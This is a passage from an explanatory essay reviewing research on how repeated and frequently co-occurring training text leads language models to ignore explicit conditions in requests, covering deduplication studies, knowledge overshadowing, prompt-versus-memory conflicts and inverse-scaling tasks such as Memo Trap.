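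Because every model in that experiment saw 100 billion tokens, the small ones received far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the amount of text with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter in their standard runs. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages. Repeated documents again made up 10% of the tokens, and only the number of repeats varied, up to 20,000.

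An intermediate count was again the most harmful. At the worst count, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repeats. To show what such small percentages cost, Chudnovsky and colleagues converted them into computation. They fitted a curve to the models trained without repeats, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Reading the curve from loss to computation shows how much computation a run without repeats would need to match the loss of a model trained with them. Dividing that amount by the computation actually used gives the compute-equivalent gain. A value of 1 means the repeats did not raise the loss.

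At the worst count, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a clean model trained with about two-thirds of the computation, so about a third was wasted. On the fitted curve, that reduction raises a clean model's loss from about 2.93 to 3.01 nats. The difference is under 3%, but the curve is so flat here that closing it takes 50% more computation. The smallest model wasted 19% of its computation. These are point estimates from a curve fitted to six models, with only one training run per setting.

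Larger models performed worst at fewer repeats. The 34-million-parameter model did worst when about 50,000 tokens occurred 1,400 times each, and the 344-million-parameter model when about 4.5 million tokens occurred 155 times each. The most harmful number of occurrences is roughly proportional to N^(−0.96), where N is the number of parameters. This trend can't extend to the largest models, because at around 60 billion parameters it reaches a single occurrence, which is no repetition at all.

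Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a much simpler system, a linear regression in which the learner is given only some of the inputs that determine the outcome. The hidden inputs act as random errors. If each error has variance 1, the errors in r independent examples partly cancel, and their sum has variance r. In r copies of one example, the error is always the same, so the sum has variance r². The learner therefore fits one random error as if r separate observations had confirmed it. With very many copies, the fit already matches the repeated examples, so adding more changes little. The peak may therefore be a general effect of duplicated data and not specific to language models.

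The recovery at high counts happens when the repeated pool shrinks as the count rises. When developers repeat an entire dataset, the pool stays the same size and the harm keeps growing. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that this harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and most steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

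A single sentence about fruit is at the harmless end of this range. If it has 10 tokens and appears 100,000 times, it makes up 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The repeated text that most damaged the 800-million-parameter model made up 10% of its corpus. A model should be able to memorise one sentence with almost no loss of its other abilities. When repetition does cause general damage, it comes from a large amount of repeated text as a whole, and there is no reason for the damage to fall mainly on requests about fruit.

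### How a model divides its capacity

The explanation that memorising the pool uses up a model's capacity depends on how much the model can store. To measure that capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, as Nguyen, Norman and Reddy did. The amount stored rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

They then trained models on different amounts of real text. With little text, the models memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting unseen text. One theory is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. With enough text, models completed passages from the training data no more often than unseen ones, so memorisation no longer explained any of the successes. Repetition works against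 this shift because it leaves a model with less distinct text to learn from. But Morris and colleagues had carefully deduplicated their text, so they did not test how a few heavily repeated passages affect a model trained on a large corpus.

Their capacity figure casts some doubt on the explanation of the peak. In the worst case for the 800-million-parameter model, the pool held 100 million tokens. Memorising it at 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) per token would take about 290 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 2.9 billion bits, so the pool would fill a tenth of its capacity, yet the model's effective size fell by more than half. By the same calculation, the pool in the 2026 study would fill less than 2% of the 344-million-parameter model's capacity.

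A model may not be able to use all of this capacity in an ordinary training run, which is shorter than the million steps for which Morris and colleagues trained each model. At the 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter that Nguyen and colleagues found, the first pool would fill between a third and three quarters of the model's capacity, which fits the explanation much better. The peak is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain.

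### Stating a fact without using it

Loss on unseen text is an average over every subject in the corpus, but the red-fruit argument depends on a more local effect, in which repeating one statement makes a model worse at questions about that statement's subject. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They further trained finished models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One condition repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

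The models then answered new questions, for example whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how often a model stated the fact but failed to use it. This gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 after training on varied examples. With more repetition, the models still recalled the fact well but did not consistently get better at using it.

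Repetition also made earlier facts less usable. After learning 20 facts in a row from repeated statements, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% after learning from varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues found that this difference depended on how the model learned the later facts, with no clear effect from how it had learned the earlier ones. The earlier facts had not disappeared, since even when a model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

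This is the best evidence for premise 3, because the models retained the statement but lost the ability to use it. However, O'Neill and colleagues trained the models on one fact at a time, whereas pre-training mixes copies of a sentence with billions of other tokens. The varied condition, which nearly closed the gap, is also more realistic for red fruit, since web pages about apples differ in wording.

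### When repetition reduces errors

Deliberate repetition can also make a model state fewer falsehoods. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested a theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The theory sets a minimum for how often a model will produce false statements:

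hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration is the mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to statements and how often such statements occur. In a hypothetical example, if 28% of facts are monofacts and miscalibration is 10%, at least about 18% of the model's statements will be false. The formula suggests that making a model overconfident about some true facts could reduce its errors, and repeating those facts is a simple way to do this.

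Miao and Kearns trained existing models further on 10,000 invented biographies. In a small T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right as most chat models do, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

These results are compatible with the damage that Hernandez and colleagues found because the tests measure different things. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on unseen text, which covers everything in the corpus, so a model does badly if it gives repeated text too much probability at the expense of the rest. Miao and Kearns let the model write biographies freely and counted how many contained false statements. A model that keeps repeating the facts it has seen most often will do well on that test.

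Miao and Kearns warn that the method could make a model more likely to bring up the repeated facts, which is close to the tendency that duplication bias depends on. Their measure would also miss the red-fruit failure, because it counts only failures of factuality, and the red-fruit answer is what Huang and colleagues call a failure of faithfulness.

Repetition can help with reasoning as well. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematical problems. With a fixed training budget, repeating a smaller set of examples improved test results more reliably than adding new ones. The gains levelled off only when the model had almost completely memorised its training set. Extensive memorisation therefore need not harm other abilities, at least during fine-tuning.

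### From worse prediction to disobedience

None of these studies tested whether repeated text makes a model break an explicit constraint. They measured loss, storage, factual error and the ability to use facts. Hernandez and colleagues list the lack of task-based tests as a limitation and note that overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely, does not always make a model worse at practical tasks.

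The damage to copying doesn't fill this gap. To leave out apples, a model has to recognise the word in the request and make the same word less probable in its answer. Induction heads instead find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more probable. Damage to them might even make a model less likely to repeat an item the user has just forbidden.

Models also go through instruction tuning after pre-training and before people use them. Hernandez and colleagues took a model whose pre-training data was 90% repeated and trained it further on computer code. It did worse than a model trained on code from scratch, but it soon forgot most of the repeated text. This suggests that memorising repeated text can do general damage that remains after the text is forgotten. However, instruction tuning usually involves far less text than this experiment, which used billions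 of tokens of code.

*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model saved after each of four passes through the pre-training data. All four versions received the same instruction tuning. The version from the first pass did best and the one from the fourth did worst, but the later three differed only minimally. Each extra pass repeated the whole dataset and also lengthened training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a few heavily duplicated passages. A lower overall score also doesn't show that a model ignored what a user had asked for.

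## When a frequent association makes a model drop a condition

Apples and red fruit can appear together in thousands of training texts that have no sentence in common. Premise 4 is that this kind of repetition also pushes a model towards the familiar answer. The evidence for this is good when a model has to supply a fact. The evidence that it makes a model drop a condition in the request is weaker and comes mostly from small or older models and artificial data.

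### Three meanings of "frequent"

An exact copy repeats the same string of text. If 5,000 web pages contain the sentence "Popular red fruits include apples, cherries and strawberries", its duplication count is 5,000. Carlini and colleagues measured this kind of frequency.

A near copy changes a few words. One page puts the cherries first, and another replaces the strawberries with raspberries. The opening words still lead to almost the same list, so near copies probably affect a model much as exact copies do.

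Co-occurrence doesn't require shared wording. A recipe for apple tart, a page about the pigments in fruit skin and a description of a still life may all mention apples, fruit and the colour red. The texts don't have to say that apples are red, so a page explaining that Granny Smith apples stay green when other fruit turns red also counts.

Researchers usually measure co-occurrence by counting the documents that contain both words, but they can convert that count into a strength of association in several ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1 million documents and 10,000 of them mention red fruit. Apples appear in 50,000 documents overall and in 6,000 of the red-fruit ones. Redcurrants appear in 1,000 overall and in 500 of the red-fruit ones. By conditional probability, apples have the stronger link, because they appear in 60% of red-fruit documents and redcurrants appear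 in 5%. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between a word's share of the red-fruit documents and its share of the whole corpus. That ratio is 12 for apples and 50 for redcurrants, so redcurrants have the stronger link by this measure. The red-fruit argument assumes that the relevant measure is something like conditional probability.

### Choosing the word that co-occurs most

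In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested whether models choose words by co-occurrence. They used the same models as Carlini and colleagues and counted words in the same corpus, the Pile. The questions came from LAMA, a collection of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. The models had to complete sentences like "The capital of Canada is".

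Models were less accurate when the correct object rarely appeared in the same documents as the subject. Kang and Choi also tried a rule that almost entirely ignores the question's meaning. Its candidates are all the correct answers for a relation, and it picks the one that shares the most documents with the subject. The rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got when choosing from the same candidates.

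In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct word did. This share was 15% when the correct word appeared in roughly 70% of the subject's documents, and 95% when it appeared in about 1%. For example, GPT-J gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. It also said that Google owned Bell Labs (5,167 documents) instead of Nokia (1,744).

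Some of that increase is automatic, because when the correct answer appears in almost none of the subject's documents, nearly any associated word will appear in more of them. But GPT-J's wrong answers were not arbitrary: for the rarest facts, they appeared on average in 26% of the subject's documents. The remaining 62% of errors need another explanation, since the model's answer was not the more frequent one.

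The Toronto error that Huang and colleagues used to illustrate co-occurrence also appears in Kang and Choi's paper, as a hypothetical example. The real errors show the same pattern, but the evidence is correlational. A document count can't show whether GPT-J had learned that Mitchell was born in Detroit and a stronger association overrode that fact, or whether it had never learned it.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the causal claim by changing the training data. They started from a saved, partly trained model and took the documents that came next in its training. They edited those in which the subject and object of a fact appeared together, for instance so that "Paris" and "France" no longer co-occurred, and repeated that stretch of training. They then compared the new model with the original to see what the co-occurrences contributed. The results support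 the link between co-occurrence and learned facts, but the researchers conclude that co-occurrence is not the only cause.

More training on the right answer does not remove the problem either. Kang and Choi fine-tuned models on some of the facts, and the models still had trouble with those that were rare in the Pile. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, say this kind of difficulty arises because models learning from a small number of texts tend to learn that certain words go together rather than how the things they name are related. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better overall in Kang and Choi's test, but they too did worse on facts whose words rarely co-occur. OpenAI has not published their training data, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile as a stand-in.

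### A surname that outweighs the rest of the name

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, set the strength of an association themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes such as birth city and employer. They then linked surnames to attributes, much as a real surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute linked to the surname. Otherwise a program drew one at random from all k possible values. The share of people who fit the pattern is therefore

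ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible cities, about 90% of people have the birth city associated with their surname. The other 10% are exceptions, and a model can get them right only by using the full name. The first and middle names work like a condition that narrows a more general request.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 people, so the surname pattern did not depend on exact copies. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions correctly about people in their training data. Larger models did no better. The researchers also trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people, but a strong surname pattern made the models do this less often.

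Wang and colleagues tested newer models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of each association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention either. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models answered each question ten times. When the ratio was higher, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently, even when they were wrong.

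This extends only the confidence part of the finding to a leading model of 2025. Subjects with a lot of Wikipedia coverage might produce both more overlap and more confidence without the association causing any particular error. The surname experiment is better evidence of causation because it varied only the strength of the association.

### Knowledge overshadowing

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied requests with more than one condition. Their term for the failure is knowledge overshadowing, which means answering a request that carries a rare condition as if it were the more common request without it. In their example, a user asks for female researchers in deep learning and the model names Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. If A is the dominant part of the request and B is the condition that the model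 drops, then

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

To create the failure, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of requests that share most of their wording but differ in one condition. In one pair, the common request is for the name of a renowned physicist, and the answer is Karen Thompson. The rare request is for the name of someone who is *not* a renowned physicist, and the answer is Jessica Hernandez. The facts are artificial, so a model can't have learned them in pre-training.

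The training set contains m statements of the common kind and n of the rare kind, and the ratio P = m/n is their relative popularity. After training, the researchers give the model the rare request and record how often it produces the common answer. This is the hallucination rate, HR. A model that never learned the common answer could not make this mistake, so they divide by the recall rate, RR, which is how often the model gives the common answer to the common request:

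R = HR / RR

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common requests and 45% of rare ones, R is 50%. The training set includes the correct answer to the rare request, so a high R can't be due to missing information.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose 100 training texts answer a request for a red fruit. In 99 of them, the request has no other condition and the answer is apples. In the other, the request excludes apples and the answer is cherries.

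A model that takes full account of the exclusion will rely on the single matching text and answer cherries. A model that ignores it will answer apples 99% of the time. Most real cases would lie somewhere between the two. Let w be the weight that each plain text has when the request contains the exclusion, compared with a weight of 1 for the text that really matches. The probability of apples is then

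99w / (99w + 1)

If w is 0.05, each plain text loses 95% of its influence, but with 99 plain texts the probability of apples is still 4.95/5.95, or about 83%. With only 9, it is 0.45/1.45, or about 31%, so cherries are more likely. The exclusion reduces each text's influence by the same amount in both cases, but it fails in the first because there are more texts to outweigh.

Pre-training also provides little incentive to fix this. In the set of 100 texts, a model that ignores the exclusion has an average loss on the answer of

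−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

If the two requests were equally common, ignoring the exclusion would add 0.69 nats to the loss, about 12 times as much as when the exclusion is rare. When it is rare, a model with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss more by learning something else.

The example leaves out that a model can learn what "excluding" means from guest lists, insurance policies and requests about other foods, and apply it to apples. That could bring w close to zero even if no training text had ever excluded apples. Whether overshadowing explains the red-fruit failure depends largely on how well this general knowledge carries over.

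### The measured rates

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on sets in which common statements outnumbered rare ones by 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. The natural-language questions covered the time and place of events, people's gender, and negation. They also used sequences of random tokens for a more controlled test. The table gives R for some of the models, in per cent.

| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
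|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | Pythia, 410 million | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Time of an event | Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Place of an event | Pythia, 410 million | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Place of an event | Llama 2, 7 billion | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Negation | Llama 2, 7 billion | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Negation | Mistral, 7 billion | 73.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 |
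| Random tokens | Pythia, 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Random tokens | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Random tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

In every row, the rate rises with the imbalance. Since the researchers set the imbalance themselves, this is direct evidence that relative frequency affects whether a model uses a condition.

The negation questions are the closest to "excluding apples", and the two models did worse on them than on questions about time and place. Their error rates on negation were already above 70% at an imbalance of 10:1, and raising it to 100:1 added only 10 to 15 percentage points. Much of the failure might come from negation itself, but the experiment did not include a balanced set, so we can't tell how often the models would ignore "not" without an imbalance.

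The task also differs from a real request to exclude something. A model that understands "not" perfectly could rule out Karen Thompson, but it would have to remember that the expected answer is Jessica Hernandez. A user who excludes apples doesn't require one particular fruit, so a model can succeed without having seen the request before.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models get larger. Llama 2 made more errors than the 410-million-parameter Pythia model in the tests on time and place, but the two families also differ in training data and design. Comparing Pythia models with each other reduces this problem, and the increase in errors with size is much smaller. On random tokens, the average error rate over the four ratios was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter model, 78% to 79% for the three intermediate sizes, and 82.1%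 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At the 100:1 ratio, the smallest model made more errors than the largest.

### The log-linear law

In February 2025 the group proposed formulas for these trends. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, report that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

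R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the relative popularity, as before, and S is the size of the model. L is the relative length of the request, its total length divided by the length of the condition. The slopes α, β and γ and the thresholds P_c, L_c and S_c are constants estimated from the experiments. The formula gives a negative rate below a threshold, so it can only apply above that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate relative length with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model replied with Kim Jong Un. The condition is the single word "singer" and the whole phrase has seven words, so L is 7. In "Name some red fruits, excluding apples", the exclusion is two of the six words, so L is 3. Adding six more words about a children's party would raise L to 6. Under the law, each doubling of L increases the error rate by β log 2, so a model should be especially likely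 to drop a short exclusion in a long request.

To estimate the constants, the researchers trained models from scratch on random tokens. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and several others with up to 13 billion. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. The paper gives the dataset's size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, both tiny for pre-training. The researchers changed only one quantity at a time, so the three formulas don't show how the effects combine.

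The red-fruit example suggests why the law contains a logarithm. Replacing 99 with any ratio P makes the odds of apples equal to P × w. If w stays the same, the logarithm of the odds rises linearly with log P. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards 100%. The random-token results in the table flatten in this way. The example is only an analogy, but it suggests that the law describes the middle of a curve and should not be extended to very large ratios.

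Zhang and colleagues then used the constants from random tokens to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so a typical prediction would be off by 4 percentage points where the true rate was 50%. If this result holds up, it would let developers estimate such errors before training.

The group's earlier results are a reason for caution. At 10:1, Llama 2 had an error rate of 78.5% on random tokens but 45.7% on the time of events, and one curve can't be close to both. This suggests that the constants depend on the task, although the two papers trained their models differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The samples are also small. Each natural-language task in the 2025 paper has 1,980 examples, which works out to ten rare statements for each ratio.

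The datasets help with premise 4 because they differ in what they repeat. In the arithmetic task, the common statements are near copies of one another, such as "8 is less than 11" and "number 8 is less than number 11". In the location task, the common statements describe unrelated events that all have the same answer. One training set has five such events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the trained model tends to answer Dubai whatever the event. Many different texts that lead to the same answer are therefore enough to produce the bias, even without repeated wording.

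### Overshadowing in ordinary pre-training

Outside these experiments, the evidence is mostly individual examples. The 2024 paper gives five prompts for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with counts of how often the model's training data mentions the requested combination and its more common counterpart. A request for outstanding female AI scientists produced a list that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio; the training data had 431 mentions for men and none for women. A request for black scientists produced several people who were not black; there were 15,204 mentions for black scientists and 120,650 for the more common counterpart.

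The negation prompt is an exception. When the researchers asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo replied that they meant Albert Einstein. The counts for this prompt were 11,365 to 7,265, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. That small imbalance is a weak explanation for the failure, which looks more like a problem with handling the word "not".

The 2025 paper adds examples from larger models. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". In the usual thought experiment the cat is alive at the start, so the model seems to have answered the famous version. Qwen, a Chinese model, named Yoshua Bengio when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. These examples were selected, so they don't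 show how often the models fail. Researchers also can't count the training texts of closed models like GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues say that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge remains an open problem.

### When the prompt disagrees with memory

Another group of studies puts a false statement in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it. These studies are useful for premise 4 because the false statement conflicts with an association from training, as an exclusion does.

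Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told language models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked them for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared the answers with word counts from the Pile.

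The more often a country's name occurred in the Pile, the more likely the models were to ignore the false capital in the prompt and give the real one. As models got larger, they did this more, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. This fits premise 4. Models were also less likely to repeat the false capital when it was a common city such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. The reverse should have happened if frequency simply made a word easier to produce.

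*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) examines how this behaviour develops. They trained a small model on biographies of 50,000 invented people, some of whom appeared much more often than others. They gave it altered biographies in the prompt and asked about the altered details. As training went on, the model came to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people, but it kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could have recalled the original detail.

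Frequency produced this difference only when the training documents also contradicted themselves occasionally. Kim and colleagues changed 1% of the details in the first paragraph about a person while leaving the later one intact. Without these errors, the model mostly followed the prompt, even on facts it could recall with high confidence. A plausible reason is that copying from earlier text had always worked in training, so training did not favour recall over copying.

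Repetition also helped in these experiments. The model learned to take facts from the prompt when documents restated facts in different words, but never did when each document stated a fact only once. Repetition within a document can therefore teach a model to use the prompt, although repetition across the corpus strengthens the memory that competes with it.

Instruction tuning can make a model less likely to give a memorised answer that conflicts with its prompt. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the memorised answer in 87% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18% after it. For OLMo, the figure fell from 55% to 21%. Results from a model that has only been pre-trained may therefore greatly overstate how often a chat model would ignore its prompt.

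### Tests on newer models

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, including recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Frequent countries made 17 of the 31 models rely more on memory. The effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with much more training data may store even rare facts so well that frequency stops mattering. They also note that they had to estimate frequency from a general word list, since developers don't publish the training data of most newer models. A simpler explanation may be that the two Qwen3 models gave the memorised capital in only 0% and 2.1% of cases with the standard wording, which leaves almost no room for a difference between common and rare countries.

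The memorised capital returned when the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is", still after the false statement. Both models then completed it with the real capital about 95% of the time. The models had learned the association all along, and the phrasing of the request determined whether it overrode the false statement. A single test with one wording therefore can't establish that a model is immune to frequent associations, or that it generally follows them over the prompt.

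The effect of later training was also less consistent than in the two models that Kim and colleagues tested. On average, it reduced reliance on memory by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but increased it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the figures may not match how these models behave in conversation.

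Repetition in the prompt can outweigh extensive repetition in training. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital twice in the prompt instead of once, Pythia models of every size followed it in 85% to 97% of cases, even though a huge number of documents in their training data contained the real capitals of well-known countries.

The researchers also tried negative statements, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model named the rejected city almost as often after these as after the positive versions. In the 12-billion-parameter model, adding "not" reduced that answer by 42 percentage points, so here the larger model made better use of the condition. But the model had little reason to name London apart from its mention in the prompt, and its strongest association, Warsaw, was still the right answer. A request for red fruits other than apples, by contrast,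 rules out the strongest association.

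## When memorised text wins over an explicit instruction

Some models, on some requests, give a memorised ending even when the user has explicitly asked for a different one. The clearest evidence comes from models released by 2023. More recent studies report many failures that look similar, but most don't test whether memorised text overrode the instruction or the model made some other mistake.

### Three checks for an override

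Three things have to be true before a failure counts as an override.

A failure counts as overriding an explicit instruction only if the request states the constraint. If a user asks for red fruits for a guest with an apple allergy, the constraint against apples is implicit, and a model that lists apples may have failed to infer it.

The model must also have had the information it needed to follow the instruction. If a user asks for a physicist who never won a Nobel Prize, and the model answers "Einstein" because it incorrectly learned that he never won one, the answer is a factual error.

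Finally, the wrong answer has to be the one the model is most likely to give when the constraint is absent. A tester can find this out only by running the request with and without the constraint.

Even a failure that passes all three checks doesn't show where the preference came from. A model may prefer an answer because it memorised a repeated sentence, because two words often occur together, or because the answer follows a general rule of spelling or arithmetic. Premise 5 is about recalled content, so a preference from a general rule does not support it.

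### A proverb with a new ending

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. One of the winners, Memo Trap, asks a model to end a well-known saying with an unfamiliar word. A typical prompt is:

*Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow*

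The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder" rather than having it write an answer, and they mark the item correct if "heavy" is more probable. Random choice would get half of the 936 items right. Another group of items requires a positive statement where the familiar text is harmful, such as racist Jim Crow laws. Paid workers who checked a sample of the items agreed with every answer, so the instructions are clear enough for people.

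In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as models used more training computation, which grows with both parameters and data. Accuracy rose slightly among the largest OPT models and the largest of Google's PaLM models, but in both families the smallest model still scored above chance and the largest below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

McKenzie and colleagues call the likely cause a strong prior. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pre-training when it conflicts with the prompt. This is a hypothesis, since the contest measured how accuracy changed with model size but did not test why.

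Memo Trap does well on the three checks. The prompt contains both the constraint and the required word, so obeying the constraint takes no outside knowledge. The contest did not include runs without the instruction, but a large model trained on much of the web would almost certainly continue "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder".

Small models may not have memorised the saying. Without it, a model is not especially likely to produce "fonder", and the recent mention of "heavy" in the prompt may be enough to make that word more probable. Some of the small models' correct answers may therefore come from not knowing the saying. If so, part of the decline in correct answers with size comes from the growth of memorisation that Carlini and colleagues measured, and it doesn't show that larger models give less weight to instructions.

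McKenzie and colleagues caution that a model might give "fonder" a high probability as the start of a longer ending that would obey the instruction, such as "fonder, and the suitcase heavy". They suggest putting a full stop after each option to rule this out. The options in their printed example already have full stops, so it is unclear how many items this problem affects.

Memo Trap should also be easier than the red-fruit request, because its prompt includes the word the model should use. "Excluding apples" includes the word the model should avoid, and mentioning a word can make it more probable.

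### Typing errors and redefined symbols

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results of two other prize-winning tasks to strong priors, but these results are weaker evidence for premise 5 because the tempting answer often isn't memorised text.

In the Resisting Correction task, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. One item uses the sentence "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the model must choose between "prios" and "priors" at the misspelt word. Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy recovered somewhat at the largest sizes in several families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest.

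The constraint is explicit and the right answer is in the prompt. But a model can give "priors" a higher probability without having seen the sentence, because it has learned how English words are spelt. That is generalisation, and according to premise 3, repetition displaces generalisation. Other items test recall by changing one word of a famous quotation. The results combine both kinds of item, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from memorised text.

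The prompt is also slightly ambiguous. Before the misspelt sentence, it gives two examples of sentences repeated correctly, and neither contains a mistake. The examples fit both copying exactly and copying while correcting mistakes, although the instruction is only to repeat the input.

The decline was steeper in two groups of models that had been further trained to be more helpful: GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained on highly rated answers, and Anthropic models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kim and colleagues saw the opposite in their biography experiments, where instruction tuning greatly reduced the number of memorised answers. One possible reason for the steeper decline is that a helpful assistant usually should correct a spelling mistake. The Anthropic models were also meant to receive input as a conversation but were given plain text, which may have affected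 their scores.

The Redefine task gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the correct answer is 4, while the usual value of π would give 3. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below it.

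The π item passes the checks about as well as Memo Trap does. But other Redefine items don't depend on recall. In one, the prompt tells the model to treat numbers as text and not to calculate, then asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, and the tempting answer is 1, the first digit of the sum, 1,107. A model would normally calculate that sum, since it is unlikely to have memorised it.

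### Larger models and a single example

Accuracy did not always keep falling as models grew. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, fell steadily on four, including Redefine, and rose throughout on one.

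Memo Trap was among the six, but accuracy only partly recovered. It fell from 54.6% with 1 billion parameters to 33.5% with 8 billion and 31.0% with 62 billion, then rose to 40.2% with 540 billion. The largest PaLM model was therefore still less accurate than chance (50%) and the 1-billion-parameter model.

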